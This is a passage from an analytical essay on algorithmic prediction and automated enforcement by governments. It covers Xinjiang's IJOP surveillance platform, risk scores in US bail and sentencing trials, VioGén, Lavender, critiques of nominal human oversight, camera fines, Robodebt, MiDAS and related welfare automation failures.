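The data also get worse once people know how the government uses them. Citizens invent code words, leave their phones at home or meet in person, so a model trained on last month's behaviour misses this month's. Officials may suppress alerts if their superiors want calm, or exaggerate them if their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell the software may overstate how reliable it is.

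Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that better AI can move this trade-off but never remove it, and that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. More computing can't make threats more common, but it may make predictions more accurate, and going from 99 to 99.99 percent accuracy would remove 99 percent of the false alarms. A second test could remove as many. If a language model that was also 99 percent accurate read the files of everyone the first system flagged, it would leave about 100 innocent people flagged, along with nearly all the threats.

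Using two tests helps only if they make different mistakes. If both rely on phone records, both may flag a man who often phones relatives abroad. Many people who will join a protest next month have not yet decided to, so some uncertainty would remain however complete the records were. Nobody has shown that software can predict political opposition with 99 percent accuracy, and Chicago's list was far less accurate than that for homicides.

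The dilemma also depends on false alarms being bad for the ruler. A government that doesn't mind locking up innocent people could set the threshold low and detain everyone flagged. The Chinese authorities came close to this in Xinjiang.

### What triggers a flag in Xinjiang

Since 2017 the Chinese government has detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to help choose whom to investigate. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a Human Rights Watch report for which technicians reverse-engineered a copy of the IJOP app that officials use.

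Besides cameras and phones, IJOP draws data from checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Officials enter details by hand, including a person's blood type, bank account and height to the centimetre. The system then flags anything it classifies as abnormal, which might be a phone that disappears from the network, a person buying petrol for a car registered to someone else, or a relative's new phone number. The app also prompts officials to record whether people use any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

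Each flag becomes a task for an official. If a household uses too much electricity, the app sends someone to ask why. The official picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances or renovation, and says whether the police should investigate further.

Human Rights Watch found from the system's app that much of IJOP seemed to run on if-then rules, such as investigating whenever the driver is not the car's registered owner. The central software remains hidden, and an intelligence contractor quoted by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, described IJOP as artificial intelligence that replaces human judgement. Like Human Rights Watch, however, Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determined detentions. According to Kang, some officials used 100-point scores and deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or being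 Uyghur. IJOP is therefore good evidence of what a government may do with predictions, though only weak evidence of how well the best AI could make them.

Phone searches in Urumqi, the regional capital, are a real case of a low base rate. Human Rights Watch (2023) found from a leaked police database that an app had searched 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018. It looked for about 50,000 files that the police considered violent or terrorist, and found matches on about 1,400 phones, or one in 860. The app compared digital fingerprints of the files, a method that very rarely confuses one file with another, but a match was still a poor sign that the phone's owner was dangerous. Only 4 percent of the matched phones, or about 56, held files that Human Rights Watch could identify as calling for violence. Twelve percent held common religious material, such as readings from the Quran,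 and 48 percent held files it could not identify.

### From a flag to a camp

A secret bulletin shows what happened to the people IJOP flagged in one week of June 2017. The Chinese government calls this and other leaked documents fabrications, but ICIJ reports that experts on such documents judged them authentic. According to the English translation, Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019), the system sent 24,412 names to officials in four southern prefectures, or roughly one in 400 of the ten million or so people who lived there.

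Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to "education and training", the government's term for the camps. They placed another 706 in criminal detention and 2,096 under preventive surveillance, and reported that they could not yet detain 5,508. The bulletin doesn't account for the remaining 419.

Errors in the data created more work for officials. Some of the people had moved away, some used phones registered to others, and some had died and someone else was using their papers. The bulletin kept these cases open, calling them "risks within risks", and told officials to search both where these people came from and where they had gone. It also ordered visits to households by police, village organisations and groups of neighbours responsible for watching one another.

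Few of the people detained seem to have been dangerous. Human Rights Watch (2020) examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom IJOP had apparently flagged and officials had sent to camps. Terrorism or extremism was the listed reason for detaining about 10 percent of them, but even their entries contained no allegations of committing or plotting violence. IJOP had also flagged a woman for links to "sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number. Her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called the number.

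### Does Xinjiang escape the dilemma?

The crackdown did not produce the open backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian's work suggests it would. *Chen Quanguo*, a 2017 China Brief article by Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, found no major unrest since the region's new party secretary, Chen, had expanded the police. In 2019 the Chinese government said that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. This doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, because with so many police and camps, the authorities might have suppressed unrest just as well by detaining people at random.

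Xinjiang's Muslims are also a small minority in a large country. Detaining a million of the region's 13 million Muslims means detaining one in 13, and the same rate across China would put more than 100 million people in camps. Even in Xinjiang, the security measures slowed trade and drove some businesses into bankruptcy, and members of the Han majority told Zenz and Leibold that many Han wanted to leave too. A ruler can more easily ignore the damage false alarms do when they fall on a group whose labour and loyalty the government can do without.

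The authorities partly countered citizens' adaptation by treating evasion as suspicious. The Aksu list includes people detained for repeatedly switching off their phones, and the app prompts officials to look out for people who avoid using their front door. These rules make it harder to hide, but they also catch people who weren't trying to, such as those whose phone batteries died.

The argument about distorted data fits Xinjiang best. An official told Human Rights Watch that quotas led his colleagues to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy, and accuse them of extremism. Later, officials cleared people too easily. When IJOP lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that all was well. A model trained on these records would have learned to classify drunkards as extremists and, later,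 to treat nearly everyone IJOP lost track of as having been in the fields.

### Whether prediction saves work

Xinjiang needed many people to run this system. Zenz and Leibold counted 90,866 security jobs advertised there in the year to July 2017, nearly all for assistant police to staff about 7,500 small street-corner stations. In a sample of recruitment rounds from 2017, the authorities filled an average of 63 percent of the places. Even so, UHRP cites an estimate that the region had 478 police and related staff per 100,000 people in 2017, more than twice the national figure. The government has also sent 200,000 officials and employees of state firms on regular visits to people's homes since 2014.

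Much of this labour would have existed without IJOP, since checkpoint guards do more than answer its alerts. But the alerts alone required a large staff. If each of the 24,412 names in the bulletin took eight hours to check, the work would have occupied about 4,900 people full time for the week, not counting camp guards.

Whether prediction saves work depends on what the government would have done without it. Checking a million people for eight hours each takes eight million hours, while checking only those flagged by the 99 percent system takes about 80,000. A government that would have investigated everyone would save 99 percent of the labour, but one that would have investigated only people it had reason to suspect would probably end up with more work. Prediction is most likely to save labour when the police already have a short list, as with the Yangs, because they can send men when the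 family buys a ticket instead of posting them outside the house all year.

IJOP fails the refusal test, because a flag has no effect if officials ignore it. Some officials in effect ignored flags by filling in forms without investigating. One of them told Human Rights Watch that there were too many tasks to do properly, and that his colleagues were tired or had qualms and wanted to leave. Language models could now do much of the reading and form-filling, and perhaps some phone interviews, but they could not take anyone to a camp.

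The system also made it riskier for officials to refuse. The app scored them on how well they completed their tasks and recorded their location when they submitted reports. During the campaign, the authorities detained officials they suspected of disloyalty, so an official from an ethnic minority who neglected the work could be detained.

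## Risk scores in bail and sentencing, and the human who signs

Officials in Xinjiang took a risk when they ignored a flag. American judges are much freer to ignore software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, because it only advises them. But if a judge would sign whatever the software recommended, the software is in effect making the decision and the judge's review is nominal. Comparing judges' decisions with and without the advice can show whether this is happening.

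### How a risk score is built

To build a risk score, designers look for facts about past defendants that tended to precede a new arrest or a missed court date. They assign points to each fact and divide the totals into bands. A local rule then attaches a recommendation to each band.

COMPAS, a commercial tool used in several US states, draws on up to 137 questions, and its owner keeps the weights secret. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is simpler, and its scoring is public. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists its nine inputs as the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. The Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, explains that race and gender are not inputs. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for the risk of violence.

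Take a 21-year-old whom police arrest for theft while he is awaiting trial on another charge. A simplified scale for the risk of a new crime, with illustrative points, might work like this:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Is under 23 | 2 |
| Had another charge pending when arrested | 3 |
| Has an earlier conviction for a minor offence | 1 |
| Missed a court date in the past two years | 1 |
| Total | 7 |

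Suppose 5 or 6 points give a score of 4, 7 or 8 points give a score of 5, and the county recommends cash bail for scores of 5 or higher. The recommendation is then cash bail, which means the defendant stays in jail unless he deposits the money. If he were 23, he would have 5 points and the recommendation would be release. The points come from statistics, but local officials choose the score at which the recommendation changes from release to bail.

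In most courts a judge or other judicial officer then decides. PBS Wisconsin described a 2018 hearing for a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The PSA recommendation was release without conditions. The court commissioner called the case a "close call" and followed the recommendation. Advice probably has the most influence in close cases like this.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

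Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The law also made release without money bail the default for everyone rated low or moderate risk, though judges could depart from it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the share of these defendants who left jail before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and fell below its old level within a couple of years.

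The Intercept (2020) reported that release without bail rose more at first, by 13 points, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Many of those released would presumably have paid bail and gone home anyway. Some judges released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without bail, while others released almost none. The median judge released 37 percent this way, overruling the default nearly two times in three. In Harris County, Texas, a federal court found that judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time, according to the law review article *Judging Risk*.

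From 2002, Virginia courts used a risk score at sentencing for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences, in order to divert the 25 percent with the lowest risk from prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical except that only those on one side were recommended for diversion. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people who received one.

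The overall incarceration rate didn't change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more often and so had higher scores. If judges had fully followed the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only four. The score measured only risk, and Stevenson and Doleac interpret the gap as a sign that judges also considered young people less to blame.

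### Two randomised trials

Trials can show more directly what judges would have done without a score. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, researchers computed the PSA for every case but showed it to the commissioner in only a random half of hearings. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on first arrests from this trial. Imai and colleagues report a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges set bail from paper files without a hearing. The table counts every case in which the official and the PSA recommendation differed on whether to require cash bail. The Utah totals combine the two kinds of disagreement that Imai and colleagues list.

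| Trial | Cases | Disagreed without seeing the PSA | Disagreed after seeing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 1,891 | 30.1% | 24.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah | 9,855 | 57.7% | 51.7% | 6.0 points |

Utah's judges disagreed with the PSA about twice as often as Dane County's commissioners did, but both groups agreed with it in about six more cases per 100 when they saw it. Utah's judges were generally harsher than the tool. When the recommendation was release, they set cash bail in about 80 percent of cases if they hadn't seen it and 72 percent if they had.

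The effect was larger for some defendants. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, like the imaginary 21-year-old, commissioners released 58 percent without cash bail when they could not see the score and 45 percent when they could. Most of the extra bail was $500 or less.

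People went on to commit new offences in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The PSA also had no significant effect on missed court dates or days in jail. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the scores didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well, and that bail itself did little. They estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested.

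*Triage Score* proposes a remedy for the second problem. A conventional score estimates what a person will do if released, so it gives the same high number to someone whom bail would stop from reoffending and someone who would reoffend with or without it. A triage score would also estimate how each decision would change the person's behaviour. Imai and colleagues describe the mathematics but have not built such a tool for courts. Dozens of US jurisdictions still use the PSA.

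At least for bail, these findings count against the argument's second premise, that machines are taking over decisions. After years of use, the scores change a small share of outcomes, and a judge still has to review each file.

### Language models as judges and drafters

A language model can read an entire case file, not just the nine facts the PSA uses, but early tests did not make full use of this ability. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the same inputs as the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It chose cash bail unnecessarily more often than the commissioners did, but it had only a list of characteristics, while the commissioners had held a hearing.

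In 2025 the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had tried on 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent even when the defendant was portrayed sympathetically, whereas sympathy swayed the judges. Jonathan Choi, another legal scholar, concluded the same year that off-the-shelf models make unreliable judges because their answers to legal questions change with the wording of the prompt. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but further improvement would not settle whether sympathy for a defendant should influence a ruling.

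*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that US federal judges have used AI, some openly and some less so, to research case law and to formulate and draft opinions. In October 2025, two of them admitted that their staff had used AI on rulings that contained serious errors, such as invented quotations. In both cases, the court issued the ruling before anyone had done the usual checks.

A machine may influence a judge more by drafting decisions than by scoring risk. A judge who receives a score of 5 still has to find reasons for the decision. A finished opinion already contains them, so the judge needs reasons only to change it. Initial bail decisions in Utah look especially easy to automate because the judge works online from the charges, a police officer's statement of a paragraph or two, and any criminal record. A model could read all of this and draft an order in seconds.

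### VioGén and Lavender

In other settings, officials seem to accept nearly every rating the software gives. Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a standard questionnaire about the case, and the software rates the risk of further violence on a scale from negligible to extreme. The rating guides how much protection the woman receives. Officers can raise the rating, but a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish research group, found that they left it unchanged in 95 percent of cases. That figure describes an older version of the system, which Spain has since revised.

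The 95 percent of ratings that officers left unchanged already reflected some of their judgement, because the software calculated them from the officers' answers, so the figure doesn't prove that the officers had stopped thinking. Nobody appears to have published how often they would have chosen the same rating without seeing it, but Dane County's commissioners agreed with the PSA recommendation 70 percent of the time when it was hidden from them. The unchanged ratings could still be badly wrong. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a Spanish judicial review of 98 killings of women, VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk.

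Lavender, an Israeli military system, is a more extreme case. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

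If the officers' account is right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At a 10 percent error rate, about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong, and checking that the target was a man would have caught only the women among them. Sania and colleagues, who compared Lavender with five other government systems, conclude that human oversight is useless when users do not carry it out. They call accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces "symbolic safeguards."

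### Green's case against human oversight

Many governments rely on a human reviewer to make their use of algorithms acceptable. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches achieves its stated aim.

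Part of Green's case rests on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Officers in an early London trial of live face recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. People do overrule algorithms, but often in the wrong cases. Green thinks reviewers have an almost impossible job, because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

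His other objection is that oversight shifts blame to lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective faced discipline. The chief himself had said the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that sold the software more responsible than the detective, because they put an unreliable system into use.

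In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on Eric Loomis's challenge to a judge's use of COMPAS in sentencing him. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they used their own discretion and received a warning about the tool's limitations. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

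The trials support only part of Green's argument. In Dane County, the commissioners' own decisions were at least as accurate as the PSA's recommendations, which would have imposed more unnecessary bail, but seeing those recommendations didn't make the commissioners more accurate. Green himself cites a study in which staff at a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline overrode many of the software's errors. His claim that American judges usually override scores in harmful ways also depends on what courts are for. Virginia's leniency towards the young is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but perhaps not if punishment should also reflect blame.

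Human discretion also spreads mistakes differently from an algorithm. Adensamer and Klausner contrast the "retail bias" of individual officials with the "wholesale bias" of an algorithm. In their example, a prejudiced caseworker who handles 12 cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year. A system with the same prejudice, used by 300 caseworkers, affects 900,000 people, none of whom can avoid it by going to another office. Human review reduces this uniformity only if reviewers make up their own minds instead of approving everything.

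### Refusing an abusive order

Green is mainly concerned with errors and bias in the everyday use of algorithms. A defender of human review could accept all his evidence and still want a person to sign, because that person can refuse a plainly abusive order. Suppose a judge approves, with good reason, 999 of every 1,000 detention orders that software drafts. The government then orders the detention of everyone who attended a peaceful rally, and the judge refuses to sign. An auditor looking at earlier years would have seen an override rate of 0.1 percent and might have recommended abolishing the review.

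This works only if the judge can recognise the abuse. A judge who reads the police officer's statement would notice that the only alleged offence was attending the rally, but an officer with 20 seconds to check whether the target is a man would not. After years of approving sound orders, a judge could also become less attentive and miss a bad one, especially if the software describes the rally as a riot.

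A judge's refusal to sign is an effective check only if it also stops the order. If five judges in 100 refuse and the system sends their files to the other 95, every order still goes out and the remaining judges each do about 5 percent more work. The power to refuse is most effective when many judges would use it, or when the law ties a case to a particular judge.

Under the refusal test, American bail decisions still depend on people, at least while the government obeys the law. The Constitution requires a judicial officer to review an arrest without a warrant soon afterwards, so if every such officer refused to approve the detentions, the state could not lawfully keep those arrestees in jail. A government willing to break the law could hold them anyway, but it would need their jailers to cooperate.

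### Signs of a nominal review

The override rate is the most obvious sign of whether human review is more than nominal, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often officials would have disagreed with the advice if they hadn't seen it. A randomised trial can measure this by hiding the advice in some cases. If officials disagree with hidden advice at rate *b* and with visible advice at rate *s*, then (*b* − *s*) ÷ *b* is the share of disagreement that seeing the advice removes. In Dane County this is (30.1 − 24.5) ÷ 30.1, or about 19 percent, and in Utah it is about 10 percent. If review were purely nominal, the share would be close to 100 percent. An agency could run the same test on VioGén by asking officers in a random sample of cases to record their own rating before seeing the software's.

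Time per case is easier to measure. An official who approves a case in 20 seconds has not read evidence that takes five minutes to read. A longer time is a weaker sign that the official read it, since officials can leave a file open without studying it. Some cases are also easy enough to decide quickly.

The meaning of both numbers depends on what officials risk by overruling the software. An official who can overrule it freely but seldom does may simply agree with it, but if overruling could end the official's career, a low override rate is weak evidence of agreement. For many American judges, the risk lies in being lenient. Stevenson and Doleac note that voters are thought to punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but may never notice one who locks up a harmless person. Kentucky elects its judges, which may help explain why they so often rejected advice to release.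 In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and successive governors backed bail reform, the jail population fell sharply after the state introduced risk scores and made other changes.

A score can also make it safer for a judge to be lenient. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for sex offences became shorter on average after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, because a judge could point to it if the person reoffended. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) observes, however, that scores which misrepresent risk can undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

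An agency can make it harder for officials to override a risk score without taking away their formal power to do so. Some agencies already require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. These rules may prevent careless overrides, but they also mean that an official with a long queue of cases can finish sooner by agreeing with the score.

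## Fines, benefit cuts and debts issued without a human decision in each case

Many governments issue speeding fines, benefit debts and tax bills with little or no human judgement in the individual case, whereas American judges still look at every bail case. These decisions are more fully automated than any others in the enforcement chain. The sums are usually small and the cases run into the millions, so an agency saves a lot of work by automating them. How safely it can do so depends mostly on how the rule is written.

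### Rules that a machine can apply

A speed limit, like the red-light rule that Baltimore's cameras enforce, is easy to enforce automatically for four reasons. A sensor can measure the breach, and a computer can look up the person liable, usually the car's owner. The penalty is fixed, so nobody has to weigh the driver's motives. And the fine stands if the owner does nothing, so officials only have to deal with people who object.

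English law adds a step because speeding can put points on a driving licence, and the points have to go to the right person. The camera can't identify the driver, so the police write to the owner, who must tell them who was driving. Failing to answer is a separate offence.

Prosecuting dangerous driving is much harder to automate. A court has to decide whether someone drove far worse than a careful driver would, and the sentence can be anything from a fine to prison. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026) lists dangerous driving among the offences for which the police cannot offer a fixed penalty.

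Benefit rules can look as simple as speed limits. A claimant's income is a number, the agency knows who the claimant is, and a formula gives the payment. If the agency thinks it has paid too much, it can demand the money back and leave the claimant to prove the agency wrong. Several of the worst failures happened because an agency automated a rule that lacked one of these four features and designed the software as if the rule had it.

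### Camera fines in England and Australia

Police in England and Wales, excluding London's Metropolitan Police, recorded 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024. According to the Home Office, cameras detected 98 percent of them, or about 6,800 a day. Cameras detected 62 percent of offences such as ignoring traffic signs.

The most common result was a retraining course, which followed 51 percent of all the motoring offences in these figures. Another 37 percent led to a fixed penalty and 12 percent to court action. The police cancelled a further 490,272 cases, about one in seven. Drivers can take the course only once in three years for the same offence, which is another condition that a database can check.

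Phones and seatbelts are harder to detect than speed because software has to interpret a picture. The Australian state of Queensland uses image recognition for this, and the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software assesses the images | 208.4 million | |
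| The contractor's staff check what the software flags | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Two officials at the state revenue office review each remaining case | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The software may assess one photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so there were fewer photographs than assessments. At 10 seconds each, checking all 208.4 million by eye would take about 330 full-time staff, while checking 2.7 million takes about four.

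The contractor's staff rejected about 95 percent of what the software flagged, and the revenue office rejected 17 percent of the rest. Queensland's fines would stop without these reviewers. The Queensland Audit Office says the contractor checks so many images partly because the software's accuracy is still improving. If it improves enough, the state will have less reason to pay for the checks. Other places are starting to use similar cameras. A trial in the English West Midlands captured almost 19,000 apparent seatbelt and phone violations in two weeks, according to the West Midlands Combined Authority's *"Belt up and switch off" Mayor issues urgent warning*, published in October 2026.

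A human reviewer can catch an error in a camera's picture, such as a wallet mistaken for a phone, but may have no way to spot an error in the data that comes with it. On some English motorways the speed limit changes with the traffic, and the cameras take the current limit from the overhead signs. The British minister Lightwood admitted in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a statement to Parliament in December 2025, that there had sometimes been a slight delay between the signs and the cameras. Some drivers had too little time to slow down, and the cameras recorded others as speeding after the limit had changed. This happened about 2,650 times from 2021, out of roughly six million camera activations. An officer checking one of these cases would presumably have seen a speed above the recorded limit and had no reason to object.

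The police couldn't at first tell which cases were sound, so they cancelled far more than the fault had affected, including tens of thousands of retraining courses. In November 2026 the Home Office withdrew its approval of the HADECS3X camera, and 154 speed cameras went out of use (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*). South Australian police withdrew 8,000 fines worth A$4.7 million that month because of a compliance problem with their mobile cameras (Cedar News, 2026, *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines*).

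### One speed limit, 52 programs

Even a speed limit leaves choices to whoever writes the software that enforces it. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and added the speed limits along the route. They asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue tickets for the drive. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

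Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets issued by different programs ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a car travels at 32 mph in a 30 mph zone for five minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence would issue 300 tickets, a program that treats the whole stretch as a single offence would issue one, and a program that allows drivers an extra 5 mph would issue none.

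Some of the variation may have come from the instructions. The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law, and gave others a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. But an ordinary speed limit doesn't specify how many offences five minutes of speeding counts as, because the people who wrote it expected an officer to stop the car once.

Officers also tend to ignore drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, with good reason. During the drive, the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. Whoever writes the software decides in advance, for every driver, whether to make the same allowance. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The other said she would if she could write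 in a secret exemption for herself.

Baseball has had similar trouble automating a precisely written rule. The rulebook defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, yet the American major league needed seven years to automate the call. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside Baseball* that the machine uses a different zone from the one in the rulebook. Umpires had never applied the written zone exactly, and players were used to the zone umpires called. The league uses the machine only when a team challenges the umpire. In its 2024 survey, 8 percent of players and coaches wanted the machine to make every call.

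Laws written for machines can also be unclear. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines rules on tachographs, devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. Software enforces these rules, but the text is often so unclear that programmers have to decide what is legal. The paper considers making the program itself the official law as one remedy.

Adding lawyers to a programming team doesn't necessarily help. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a program that advises people in debt. Six teams paired a programmer with a law student, and the rest had only programmers. Two of the 15 programs, one from each type of team, correctly handled all three kinds of debt in the text. Some of the others stopped as soon as a user mentioned owing child support, so the user never learned about relief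 from student loans. The law students mostly understood the law, but the flowcharts and outlines they gave the programmers didn't convey what they meant. Five of the six mixed teams also adopted stricter tests for student loan relief than the law requires, because strict tests were easier to code.

Language models now write such programs too. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading models turn ten provisions of European law into formal logic, then used a solver to find every case in which two versions gave different answers. Even versions with almost the same structure gave different answers in many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans law enforcement from using AI to categorise people by race, a question on which legal commentators also disagree. An agency that used one of these programs would be adopting one answer to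 a disputed legal question, possibly without anyone there knowing it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automated a benefit rule without the income data the rule required. Unemployment benefit there depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office could supply only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. The welfare agency's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

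Take an invented claimant who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then claims A$550 a fortnight for the other half. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight:

1. Her tax record shows 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000.
2. The software divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no work.
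3. At that income she would lose half of A$900, so her benefit should have been A$100 instead of A$550.
4. The software concludes that the agency overpaid her A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she receives a debt of A$5,850.

She owes nothing, because she earned nothing while she was claiming. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but people usually claim unemployment benefit because their pay has changed.

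Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. The new system sent a letter telling the claimant to explain the mismatch online. People who didn't reply, or who couldn't find payslips that were several years old, got the averaged debt, often with a 10 percent recovery fee. The agency had previously started about 20,000 such inquiries a year, and the new system started that many in a week at its peak.

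In 2021, the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Escher and colleagues cite research that attributes its hasty design partly to a wish to look tough on welfare and save money, so better programming alone might not have prevented it.

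### MiDAS

Robodebt issued debts. MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, also issued findings of fraud, although fraud requires intent and databases do not record what people intended.

MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly, in this case across the weeks of a quarter. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system treated that as proof of fraud.

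People had to repay the disputed money and pay a penalty of four times that amount. Someone the system accused of fraudulently taking US$3,000 could owe US$15,000 before interest.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. In total, about 44,000 findings were false, including nearly 10,000 that staff had helped to make.

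### Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures. Its Smart Check, one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compare, scored applications for welfare payments and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. A caseworker investigated each flagged application, so the system could not refuse anyone a payment itself. The city left out nationality, gender and age, used a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and paid outside experts to review it.

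MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. They found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in training. When the city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at identifying the applications that needed investigating.

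Smart Check is a much weaker case of automation than Robodebt or MiDAS because a person made every decision. It suggests that careful design can limit the harm without making the predictions good. Its designers tried to predict which applications contained mistakes from 15 facts about each applicant, a task closer to scoring defendants for bail than to enforcing a speed limit.

### Welfare and tax decisions since 2025

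Governments have continued to automate these decisions. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 job seekers between 2022 and 2024. A change in the law had given officials discretion over whether to cancel, which meant considering the person's circumstances first. The software kept cancelling payments automatically, as it had under the old law, even though the penalty was no longer fixed. Robodebt had a different flaw, the lack of a measurement. The cancellations affected far fewer people than Robodebt did, but they continued for a year after the royal commission's report on that scheme.

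In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. The records had many gaps. Some parents in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so British border records didn't show their return. Others had booked flights and never taken them. HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records that would have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain. It stopped the payments first, and families then had to prove that they still lived in the country.

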